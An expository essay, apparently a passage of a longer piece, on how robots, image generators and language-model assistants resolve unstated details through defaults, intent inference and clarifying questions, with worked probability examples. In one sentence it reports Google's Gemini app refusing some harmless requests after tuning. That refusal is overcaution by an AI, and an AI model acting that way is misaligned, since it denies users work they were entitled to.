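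The closest evidence comes from empty instructions, which leave everything open. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 no instruction in familiar pick-and-place scenes, it still mostly grasped at the object from the task it had learned there. A vague request would be a better test. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable scenes, each with several objects that the robot could pick up. Its instructions always single out one object, so reaching for any other counts as an error. Researchers could instead ask for "an object", record which one the robot reaches for, and compare the results with the training data.

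Some fixes could make vague requests harder to interpret. If someone says "put this away" beside an open drawer, the drawer is good evidence of what they want. A policy trained to ignore visual cues to the task might ignore the drawer as well as misleading camera angles. No result here shows this happening, but tests that use only precise instructions would not detect it.

Other researchers try to detect when an instruction leaves something open. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) counts an instruction as unambiguous only if it picks out one target, or a fixed set of targets, and allows no conflicting actions. "Deal with the cup" is ambiguous even with one cup in the room, since it could mean standing the cup upright, moving it or throwing it away. *CLUE* (2026) looks for signs in a model's attention that a phrase such as "the apple" matches several things in view, so that the robot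 can ask which one the user means.

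## Is the typical reading the one the user meant?

When an instruction leaves a detail open, a policy trained on recorded behaviour does what people usually did. This is often a good guess, because people tend to leave out what seems obvious. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation is cooperative, with speakers giving about as much information as listeners need and listeners counting on that. A diner who orders filet mignon doesn't ask for it to be cooked, because restaurants do that anyway. A player who asks for wood doesn't add "but not from my walls" for much the same reason. Players in the recordings presumably seldom take wood from their own houses.

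On this view, an agent misunderstands a request if it treats every unstated detail as a free choice, and usually gets it right if it follows custom. But custom describes people in general, and the person making the request may want something different.

### Wishes that the world reveals

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, showed how an agent could infer some unstated wishes from its surroundings. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to say that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. But Alice has been walking around this room for some time and the vase is still whole, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it. Their method looks for the preferences θ that best explain what the robot finds when it arrives:

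p(current state | θ) = Σ p(past actions that lead to this state | θ),

where the sum runs over everything Alice could have done beforehand. The room reveals little about whether she minds people walking on the carpet, since it would look the same either way.

In small simulated rooms, the robot went around the vase. When it found a basket of apples near some apple trees, it picked more apples without being asked. It failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have stayed intact there whether or not she cared about it, so the robot had no evidence of her wishes and broke it. The method also relied on hand-coded features and complete knowledge of how each room worked, so it demonstrated the idea, but a Minecraft agent could not use it directly.

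The same reasoning would protect the oak by the door. Its owner needed a lot of wood to build the timber house beside it, but left it standing even though it was the nearest tree. A policy that habitually goes to the nearest trunk would cut it down. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021), which describes a follow-up to this work, gives the example of someone who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. They will move carefully, even if they have never seen one before, because somebody clearly put effort into it.

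Common sense therefore includes more than knowing what people usually do. Copying other players and reasoning about this player lead to the same behaviour for the walls of the house, but to different behaviour for the oak.

### What the choice of words reveals

Typical behaviour can be a poor guide to what a speaker wants. VPT learned largely from videos aimed at beginners, so its typical behaviour may not suit a player who has already finished a house. Habits can also reflect convenience, as when players chop the nearest tree without preferring its wood. People also often specify a detail because they want something unusual.

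A listener can take this last point into account by asking why the speaker chose these words. Linguists call this pragmatic inference. Rational speech act models turn Grice's idea into a calculation. According to *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021), the models' predictions of how people behave have consistently proved correct.

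*A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) illustrates the approach with three faces. One has a moustache, one has glasses and a moustache, and one has glasses and a hat. A speaker who wants to pick out one face says "glasses". Two faces have glasses, but someone who meant the face with the hat could have said "hat", which describes only that face.

Suppose speakers choose each word in proportion to how often a literal-minded listener would then pick the right face. For the face with the hat, "hat" always works and "glasses" works half the time, so speakers say "glasses" a third of the time. For the face with glasses and a moustache, both words work half the time, so speakers say "glasses" half the time. If the faces are equally likely to begin with, "glasses" refers to the face with glasses and a moustache 60% of the time.

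The general rule is

p(intent | words) ∝ p(words | intent) × p(intent).

Applied to VPT's pickaxes, with invented numbers, it gives a clear answer. Suppose players want a stone pickaxe 80% of the time and a wooden one 20% of the time. Those who want wood say "wooden" 90% of the time. Those who want stone say it 2% of the time, by mistake. When the agent hears "wooden", the two possibilities have the weights

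- wood: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.180
- stone: 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016

and wood is 0.180 / 0.196, or about 92%, likely. The word outweighs the habit because people who want stone almost never use it.

A prior over behaviour has no model of the speaker, so it can't account for this. The captioned VPT learned to connect words with actions, but the words came from players describing their own games. If players said "wooden" around 10% of the times they made a wooden pickaxe and 5% of the times they made a stone one, the same rule would make wood only 33% likely. Interpreting the instruction depends on how often people who want an action use the word, but the agent would have learned how often the word accompanies the action.

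The calculation also shows when silence favours the typical reading. If the player doesn't say "wooden", the probability that they want wood falls from 20% to 2.5%. This puts the common-sense argument in numbers, and it depends on people with unusual wishes nearly always stating them. If they did so only 30% of the time, the probability would fall only to 15%. And if the owner of the oak thinks it's obvious that nobody should cut it down, they won't mention it, so their silence is no evidence that they don't care.

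### Who gets the wrong result

Suppose the words don't help, and 80% of users want one reading while 20% want another. An agent that always chooses the common reading fails 20% of users. An agent that picks at random in the same proportions, 80 to 20, fails

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

On average, random choice does worse than always choosing the common reading, and no other mixture does better. But the two agents differ in which users they fail. The agent that always chooses the common reading gives the majority what they want every time and the minority never. When the agent chooses at random, half of the failures fall on the majority. Minority users still get the wrong result 80% of the time, so they gain only a little, while everyone else does considerably worse.

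Choosing a reading at random becomes more attractive if the user can see several attempts and keep one. With four independent attempts, a minority user has a 59% chance of finding what they wanted, and the overall failure rate drops to about 8%. Four attempts that all used the common reading would still fail 20% of users. Random choice suits pictures and pieces of text, which are quick to produce and easy to discard, but not an agent's irreversible actions, such as cutting down an oak.

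The share of users who want something other than the typical reading can also be larger than it first appears. If a request leaves ten unrelated details open, and 80% of users want the typical option for each, only about 11% want the typical option for all ten.

### Defaults in image generators

Such choices are easy to measure in image generators, the kind of system from which STEVE-1 took its two-stage design, because one prompt can produce hundreds of pictures. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) gave two commercial generators four prompts that describe a human without any details: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic". Each generator made 400 pictures per prompt, and face-analysis software classified the people in them.

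| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The software classified 96.4% of all the people as white. It can make mistakes, and it assigns only two genders, but such errors could hardly produce such lopsided figures. The average apparent age was 32 for GPT Image and 27 for Gemini.

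Neither generator's images match the world's population, in which about half of people are women and most are not white. The two also have opposite defaults for gender, so the "typical" person depends on which model the user chooses. A user who wanted a woman and typed "a human being" into GPT Image would need about 125 attempts, on average, to get one.

Many users who type "a person" have no particular person in mind and would accept any of these pictures. For them no single picture is a failure, and the default is visible only across many pictures. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) blurs this distinction between a single picture and a pattern when it counts any attribute that the prompt doesn't imply as a hallucination. A wedding cake has to have some colour, so by that definition nearly every picture of one contains a hallucination. The paper's more useful observation is that a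 generator may make the cake tall, tiered and white every time.

Image models also default to a particular place and time when the prompt leaves the setting open. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared pictures that five openly available models made from prompts naming one of six countries or none. When the prompt named no country, the pictures most resembled those for the United States, with a similarity score of 0.892, and tended to look modern. The score is relative, however, and pictures of China and Korea resembled each other almost as much, at 0.888.

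In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model generates a picture, usually without showing the user the result. The language model, rather than the image model, may therefore fill in what the user left open. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected rewritten prompts from three such systems for 280 everyday scenes, with and without a named country. Naming the United States changed the rewritten text least, so the default in these rewrites was also closest to American.

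Naming a different country replaced one typical reading with another. For Finland, the systems added words such as "snow", "pine" and "birch", even when the prompt was about advertising or politics. For Switzerland, they added "alps", "chalet" and "fondue". When a user asks for an office in Finland, the system fills in what it associates with Finland.

To test whether the rewriting was responsible, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts to two image models that don't rewrite prompts. Kangaroos were distinctive of the Australian pictures, and pubs of the British ones, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image models added some stereotypes of their own. The main comparison covered one company's rewriting and four English-speaking countries, so rewriting may matter less elsewhere. Still, the rewriting plays a similar role to STEVE-1's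 text-to-goal translator, which can settle a detail before the policy receives its goal.

The image model settles any details still open after this stage as it generates the picture. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from an image model's internal activity partway through generation. After 6 of 28 steps, it could answer many questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint that the prompt had left open. Its answers about colours, textures and clothing improved much more in later steps, which suggests that the image model settles these details later. However, the information may have been present earlier in a form the language model couldn't read.

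None of this shows how often a default matches what a particular user had in mind. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a small language model write a full description from only what was left. The model recovered 14.8% of the missing details. This probably underestimates how well guessing works in practice, because the researchers removed details at random, favouring important ones, whereas people tend to leave out what a listener could guess.

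Developers can change a default, but the new one can also be wrong. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people three weeks after launching the feature. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), by a Google senior vice president, explains that the company had tuned the app to show a range of people because a user who asks for football players or someone walking a dog may want that variety. The tuning didn't account for prompts where a range was clearly inappropriate, including some about particular historical settings. The app also became too cautious, refusing some harmless requests.

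The tuning changed how the model filled a gap in "someone walking a dog", but for a historical scene it worked against something the words implied. In terms of the pickaxe calculation, Google had changed p(intent) without giving enough weight to p(words | intent), so a better default for vague prompts also affected specific ones. Two years later, software classified 95.9% of the people in Balestrio's Gemini pictures as white, far from the range Raghavan described. The two cases involve different models accessed in different ways, so they don't show that Google abandoned the idea.

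### Why language models favour typical answers

Language models also return to the same few answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average cosine similarity between the answers was above 0.8. Different models gave similar answers too. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

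Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this proves. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they are similar even if their ideas differ. In their tests, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two or three times as often, which leaves a real but smaller effect. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

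They accept that one answer dominates. In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% included the river. Many of the rarer ideas came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave just one metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

In other tasks, different models favour different answers. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined 1.1 million poems by 16 models and found that the models overused a small set of words, opening phrases and rhymes. The ones they overused varied with the model's family and size and with the prompt.

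One proposed cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. People rate answers, and developers train a reward model on those ratings. They then train the language model to earn high rewards while keeping it close to the original model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people give higher ratings to familiar text. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to call the more predictable answer more helpful. Predictable text may also be clearer, so this preference may not be only a bias.

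If raters' preference for typical text has strength α and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has weight β, the best policy under this training is

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer)^γ × exp(quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β,

where p₀ is the starting model's distribution. As with VPT's penalty, equal rewards would preserve the original odds between two answers, but the preference for typical text makes the rewards unequal and so raises those odds to the power γ.

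Suppose that two readings are equally good answers to the words, that the starting model chooses them 80 to 20, and that users want them in the same proportions:

| γ | How often the model gives the typical reading | Failures among all users | Failures among minority users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 32% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 24% | 94% |
| 3 | 98% | 21% | 98% |

A stronger preference for typical text reduces the total number of failures but concentrates them among the minority of users who meant something less typical. A developer who measured only average satisfaction would see an improvement.

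Ratings don't fully explain the loss of variety in models' answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of language models with published versions from every stage of training. One line of models first learned to imitate step-by-step answers from two other models. This removed 62% of the variety in meaning among its answers, and the next stage, training on preferences, removed another 4%. In a second line, which imitated a broader mix of answers, the same two stages removed 38% and 23%. Models that skipped both stages and were trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93%.

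This kind of training doesn't always make answers too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared the variety of models' answers with that of the target data and found that some models' answers were too varied.

Asking for several answers at once can bring some variety back. *Verbalized Sampling* tests a prompt that requests, for example, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. On creative writing tasks, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at run time cannot solve the problem alone, but they tested stopping models from reasoning before they answered, not asking for several answers at once. A list also gives a user with an unusual wish something to choose from, as in the example with four attempts.

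Answers can improve even as they become less varied. On story prompts, both of Olmo's main lines lost about 63% of their variety, yet a language-model judge preferred their stories to the starting model's more than 97% of the time. The loss is harder to defend where people want different things. On a set of questions about contested values, the line trained on two models' answers lost 78% of its variety. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each example and found that reward models predicted the ratings less well when people disagreed about which of two similarly good answers was better.

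## What do language-model assistants do with vague requests?

When a user asks an assistant to plan a week in China, the request doesn't mention a budget or a pace, but the plan has to have both. A language model learns from text which words tend to follow which, and when two plans fit the request equally well, those patterns determine which one it writes.

Unlike STEVE-1's policy, which receives the request as a single vector, an assistant's network can refer back to every word of the request as it writes the answer. This removes one way of losing a detail, but the detail may still not affect the answer. The robot policy π0.5 also has access to every word of its instruction, yet it often follows the scene instead of the instruction.

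After pretraining, developers train assistants further on people's ratings and other rewards, so an assistant's habits don't come only from its pretraining text. Its default, the choice it makes when neither the request nor the context favours another, could come from either stage. An assistant also has more ways to deal with a gap in a request, since it can reason about what is missing, look for the answer in files or on the web, or ask the user.

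### Requirements that nobody stated

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements missing from the prompt. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the requirements for its task, and automatic checks tested the answers against all 20.

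In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Defaults thus cover what nearly every user wants much better than what a particular situation requires. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025. The one trained to reason before answering did best, at 44.7%, so newer models may meet more unstated requirements.

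Whether a model met an unstated requirement depended heavily on the rest of the prompt, and updates could remove behaviour that developers relied on. From one model version to the next, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. For example, between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers to prompts that didn't ask for skimmable text became 48% less likely to be skimmable.

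Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem, because models follow each one less reliably when the prompt contains many. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a smaller model, Llama 3.3 70B. A few requirements conflicted, but models also met many of the non-conflicting ones less often. Yang and colleagues got better results with an automatic search for the requirements worth stating, which left out many that the model met without being told.

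### What coding agents choose

Defaults are easier to see in software, because a program has to use some particular tool and anyone can check which. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 prompts that named no tool, such as "i need a database, what should i use". They used three Claude models and four small starter projects.

Some defaults were nearly fixed. The agent chose GitHub Actions for running tests automatically in 152 of 162 identifiable picks, and Stripe for payments in 64 of 70. Other defaults depended on the project. The agent always picked Vercel to host JavaScript web projects, but usually picked Railway for the Python one. In 12% of picks, it wrote the feature itself instead of using an outside product.

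Amplifying, the firm behind the study, sells benchmarks to makers of developer tools, and it later repeated the prompts with newer models. Its *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that the share of custom code rose from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% for Claude Fable 5. The change was largest for "add caching", a request to store recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache and usually added Redis, a separate product, while Fable 5 wrote its own 57% of the time.

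A homemade cache and Redis both satisfy the request. The homemade cache is simpler and suits a program that runs as a single process, while Redis suits one that will soon run on several machines. A user who plans to use several machines but gets a homemade cache has the wrong design, even though nothing they said was false or unclear. All 16 of Fable 5's homemade caches came with a note naming Redis as the later replacement, so the user can at least see what the agent assumed.

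Defaults can also be poor for the task. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, asked eight older models to start projects that need high speed or close control of memory, such as a trading platform. Python is a weak choice for these, but the models used it in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for such work. When the researchers asked the same models to rank the best languages for each project, the rankings only weakly predicted which languages the models then used. A model can evidently have learned relevant information that its default doesn't reflect.

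### Defaults that give way

An assistant can have a strong default and still drop it when the context favors another choice. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to add a feature to a small web program. Each task allowed two designs that worked equally well, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text. With no similar code in the project, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. When the researchers added code that consistently did the opposite, the agents followed that code in 359 of 360 runs.

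In terms of habit times fit, if the default has odds of 359 to 1, the existing code would have to fit the other design about 129,000 times as well to reverse those odds. The calculation is rough, since it pools six different choices. The prompt also told the agents to follow the project's conventions, so they were partly obeying an instruction. Still, the coding agents abandoned a nearly universal habit after reading a few files, whereas the captioned VPT often made a stone pickaxe even when the request said "wooden".

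The files the agents read strongly affected which design they chose. They adopted the less usual design 96% of the time when three examples of it appeared in code that handled the same kind of data, but 4% of the time when the three examples were in a parallel part of the program and the nearby code did the opposite. The agents did see the distant examples, and some discussed the conflict before following the nearby code. The default therefore came largely from the project rather than the model, but a project's conventions can be wrong too. Old code shows what an earlier programmer did but seldom why, and the user may want to abandon it.

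In tests where all the existing code did the opposite of what the user wanted, the agents never produced the user's design without guidance. They produced it in 59 of 60 runs when given a sentence that stated the design and said it took precedence, and in 38 of 60 when given a code sample instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't follow the sample in any of the 15 runs about IDs, perhaps because a sample, like a video clip given to GROOT, doesn't indicate which of its details are requirements.

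Override is therefore rare in these tests when the user states which option they want. But a user who doesn't know that IDs can be numbers or text won't write a rule saying which to use.

### What missing details cost

The coding studies record the choices that assistants make, most of which would satisfy someone. Other researchers compare assistants' answers to a vague request with their answers to a complete version of it.

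Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online communities. A typical one shows a metal fitting on a ceiling and asks how to remove "this". The researchers had a language model rewrite each question to state what it left implicit, and people checked the rewrites. With the rewritten questions, GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. Letting GPT-5 search the web raised its score on the original questions by 7.6 points, less than rewriting did.

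Some of this gain comes from added information rather than clearer intent. The rewritten questions also describe the picture and may name the video game in it, which helps a model that couldn't recognise the game from the screenshot. This may be why the smallest model gained most. The gain on everyday questions could be smaller, because the researchers had discarded questions that strong models already answered well.

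When an agent works through many steps, a wrong guess early on can spoil everything after it. *LHAW* took tasks that agents could do, or partly do, and removed one or two details from the instructions, such as which file to use or what counts as a top customer. The final set has 285 such tasks. The clearest results come from 100 that require outside tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved the complete version of each of these in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of them with details missing, and 78% when it could question a simulated user who knew those details.

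These failure rates don't estimate how often vague requests fail in ordinary use. The researchers tested each shortened task on agents first, and they chose half of the 100 tasks because the agents had always failed them. The comparison between kinds of missing detail is more informative. Opus 4.5 solved 37% of tasks that lacked a rule or threshold, 41% of those that lacked a data source, and 92% of those that lacked background knowledge, though there were few in this last group. Presumably an agent can often work out what a term means in a company, but it can't look up a threshold that only the user knows.

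How a request leaves out a detail also matters. In a separate comparison, the researchers replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file" instead of deleting them. This could be harder for agents, because a deleted detail is sometimes obviously missing, whereas "the file" reads like a complete instruction. Agents often confidently picked the wrong file.

### Unaware, assuming or asking

Whether an agent notices what a request leaves open is a separate question from whether it guesses well. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied the first question in deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations.

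The team first studied what people actually leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used a report-writing agent for two weeks, rewording each question until they were satisfied. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included information missing from the first, most often the right technical term or the scope, such as a period or population. The team then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from benchmark questions, and graded the agents' reports against the original questions.

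The table shows results for one benchmark, ResearchQA, when all the important details were missing. A score of 1 means a report covered everything the original question called for.

| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, vague question | Unaware | Stated an assumption | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 87% | 13% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 74% | 8% | 18% |
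| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 93% | 6% | 1% |

Scores fell by between 26% and 53% on the other two benchmarks. An agent was "unaware" if it answered as if nothing were missing. Awareness varied with the kind of question. DR Tulu stated an assumption in about half of its runs on one of those two benchmarks.

One original question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to stop bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the words about surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The drug is also used for that, so DR Tulu answered a reasonable reading of the question it received. Part of the measured loss comes from cases like this. *LHAW* tried to exclude them by discarding any shortened task that had become a different but complete one.

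Readers had little warning, because the proportion of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly when details were missing from the request. The report on tranexamic acid, for example, covered the wrong patients, but a user could check every reference in it and find no other fault.

Stating an assumption did not reliably protect the quality of the answer. In three of the four conditions, each with a different kind of detail removed, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents unaware that a detail was missing. This is a correlation, and Wen and colleagues plausibly suggest that agents may notice mainly large gaps and pass over small ones that they can guess correctly. A fair test would give an agent the same vague questions with and without an instruction to state its assumptions. The scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an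 assumption, which is that the user can see and correct it.

Wen and colleagues also looked for the agents' habits in their search terms. When questions were vague, fewer search words came from the user, and more could not be traced to the question, earlier searches or the documents found. They interpret this as greater reliance on what the model learned in training. Part of this shift occurs because a vague question has fewer specific words to reuse. The search results are another source of bias. If more papers discuss the drug for coughing up blood than for tonsil surgery, a search engine could steer the report toward coughing up blood, regardless of the model's habits.

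### Pretraining or later training?

For VPT, researchers could run the pretrained policy without a goal and observe its default behavior. None of the studies of vague requests above compares an assistant with its pretrained model in this way, so none shows that an assistant's default comes from pretraining.

Some defaults fit that explanation. Python and its popular libraries are common in public code, and *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that the libraries coding agents import in real projects closely follow the norms of each programming language. But Twist and colleagues leave open whether pretraining or later training is responsible. Popularity also can't explain every default. Ong and Vikati's agent never chose Redux, a long-established tool for JavaScript applications, as its main recommendation, although it mentioned it 23 times.

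Later training is the more likely source of other defaults. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers build in common format requirements at that stage, though they did not test this. GPT-4o's formatting changed within three months, which supports their suggestion if the two versions share most of their pretraining, as seems likely. The increase in custom code between Claude models could come from pretraining or later training, since the newer models had more recent pretraining data and different later training. They were also better at programming, which makes writing a cache a more sensible choice.

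Studies comparing base models, which have had only pretraining, with finished assistants show that later training changes a good deal. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' answers over many calls strayed from a target distribution, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.20, a version with trillions more words of ordinary pretraining scored 0.17, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.54. In the OLMo-2 family, the mismatch grew at every stage of later training. These results suggest that later training can make a model repeat itself more, but they don't show which answer it will repeat.

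The effect of training models to follow instructions varies by model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined cases where a cultural norm conflicts with a person's own preference. The training made Llama more likely to follow the preference, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm.

The best evidence that pretraining shapes how assistants handle vague requests comes from *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). The researchers took two pretrained models and trained separate copies of each on two sets of instructions. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their instruction data. The result may not carry over to choices of tools or travel plans, and the two main models also differed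 in size and design. The study also did not test the training on ratings that shapes today's assistants.

A similar experiment could settle the matter for vague requests. Researchers would take an open model family with a published version from each stage of training, give every version the same request many times, and record how often it makes each choice. Suppose the base model picks one of two equally suitable designs 80% of the time:

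| Share after later training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 80% | The pretrained habit carried over |
| 98% | Later training strengthened the pretrained habit |
| 20% | Later training replaced it |

They would then repeat the later training on a different base model. If the two models started with different defaults but ended up with the same one, the later training would be responsible.

The comparison is difficult because a base model may not treat a request as something to answer. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produced gibberish when prompted in the format that assistants use. A fairer method would show every version the same few examples of requests and answers, chosen to favour neither design.

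Base models can also have assistants' habits. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. A default in such a base model could therefore have come from an earlier model's post-training. The experiment would need a model family whose pretraining data can be inspected, which rules out the Claude and GPT models used in most of the results on coding agents.

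## When should an assistant ask instead of guessing?

Asking the user can settle a detail that a request leaves open, but it takes up the user's time. If the answer settles the matter, an assistant should ask when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question,

where p is the probability that its best guess is right. Suppose a wrong guess costs the user 30 minutes and a question costs 2. If the assistant is 80% sure, guessing costs 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, guessing costs 1.5 minutes on average, so it should guess. The two options cost the same at about 93%.

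The confidence needed to justify a guess rises with the cost of a mistake. For a question that costs 2 minutes:

| Cost of a wrong guess | Guess only if at least this sure |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 93% |
| 5 hours | 99.3% |

The user's answer often leaves some doubt. The general rule, which M R and colleagues take from decision theory, is to value a question by how much its answer improves the expected outcome. Suppose a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes and asking takes 2. A question that lowers the chance of a wrong guess from 20% to 10% saves 3 minutes on average, so it is worth asking. One that lowers it only to 15% saves 1.5 minutes, which is less than the time it takes to ask.

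The value of a question also depends on what the user wants the result for. In an example from M R and colleagues, someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

### Confidence about this user

The rule works only if p is the probability that this user means the chosen reading. A language model's confidence may instead reflect how common the reading was in its training data, or how strongly later training favoured typical answers.

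Suppose a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes and 80% of users want the typical reading, but raters' preference for familiar text has raised the model's probability for that reading to 94%. At 94%, guessing would waste about 1.8 minutes on average, so the model stops asking. Guessing actually wastes 6 minutes on average, because 20% of users want something else.

A figure that is right on average can be wrong for a particular person. Suppose 90% of users are beginners and the rest are experts. If 99% of beginners and 59% of experts want the typical reading, then 95% of all users want it. An assistant that applies the 95% to everyone will always guess, and each expert will lose 12.3 minutes on average. To do better, it needs evidence of whether the user is a beginner or an expert, which the user's wording or files may provide.

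### Calibrating a robot's confidence

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with unreliable confidence by checking it against cases with known answers. In their system, KnowNo, a language model plans a robot's next step. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter:

1. The language model proposes four possible steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
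2. The model gives each option a score, which is its probability that the option is right.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for producing sets of answers with a known error rate. The researchers collected 400 scenarios and labelled the right option in each. To get the right plan 85% of the time, they set the threshold low enough for the right option to pass in at least 85% of these scenarios, with a small margin for chance. If the threshold is 0.10 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.75 and the metal bowl 0.15, both pass and the robot asks.

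This guarantee doesn't require accurate scores from the model. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, it was biased towards the options labelled D and E and against A and B. The system still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. Calibration can therefore correct for confidence learned from the wrong population, as long as the 400 scenarios resemble the ones the robot will face.

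But the guarantee is only an average. A success rate of 85% could mean that the robot is always right for 80% of users and right only 25% of the time for the rest. The guarantee also treats all mistakes alike, so microwaving a metal bowl counts the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl. The rule for asking would set a stricter standard for the microwave.

A real robot in an office kitchen chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time with KnowNo and 62% of the time when it never asked for help. With KnowNo, it completed the task in only 76% of attempts because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. A simpler method that treated the model's scores as accurate had to ask in 81% of cases to plan equally well, while KnowNo asked in 67%. Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced the amount of help needed by 10% to 24%.

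These results assume a user who always answers correctly. In a food-sorting task, the researchers simulated someone who strongly preferred eggs and fruit to doughnuts and sweets, and told the language model only some of these preferences. A real person might answer carelessly or have less consistent tastes, and then the guarantee would not hold.

### Training models to ask

KnowNo asks a person to choose among options the model has already generated. M R and colleagues instead trained an assistant to come up with useful questions under a limit. They used the same photograph descriptions with missing details as the earlier test, in which a small language model recovered about 15% of the details without asking anything. In the new test, the assistant could ask one question per missing detail before writing its description. Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, played the user. It had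 the full description and was told to answer only what the assistant asked.

Training rewarded the assistant for the share of missing details that its final description included. That share rose from 27.7% before training to 78.2% after. When neither version could ask questions, the trained one guessed no better than the untrained one, so the gain came from asking better questions.

The trained assistants found it harder to decide when to stop asking. When they could choose how many questions to ask, they asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per missing detail.

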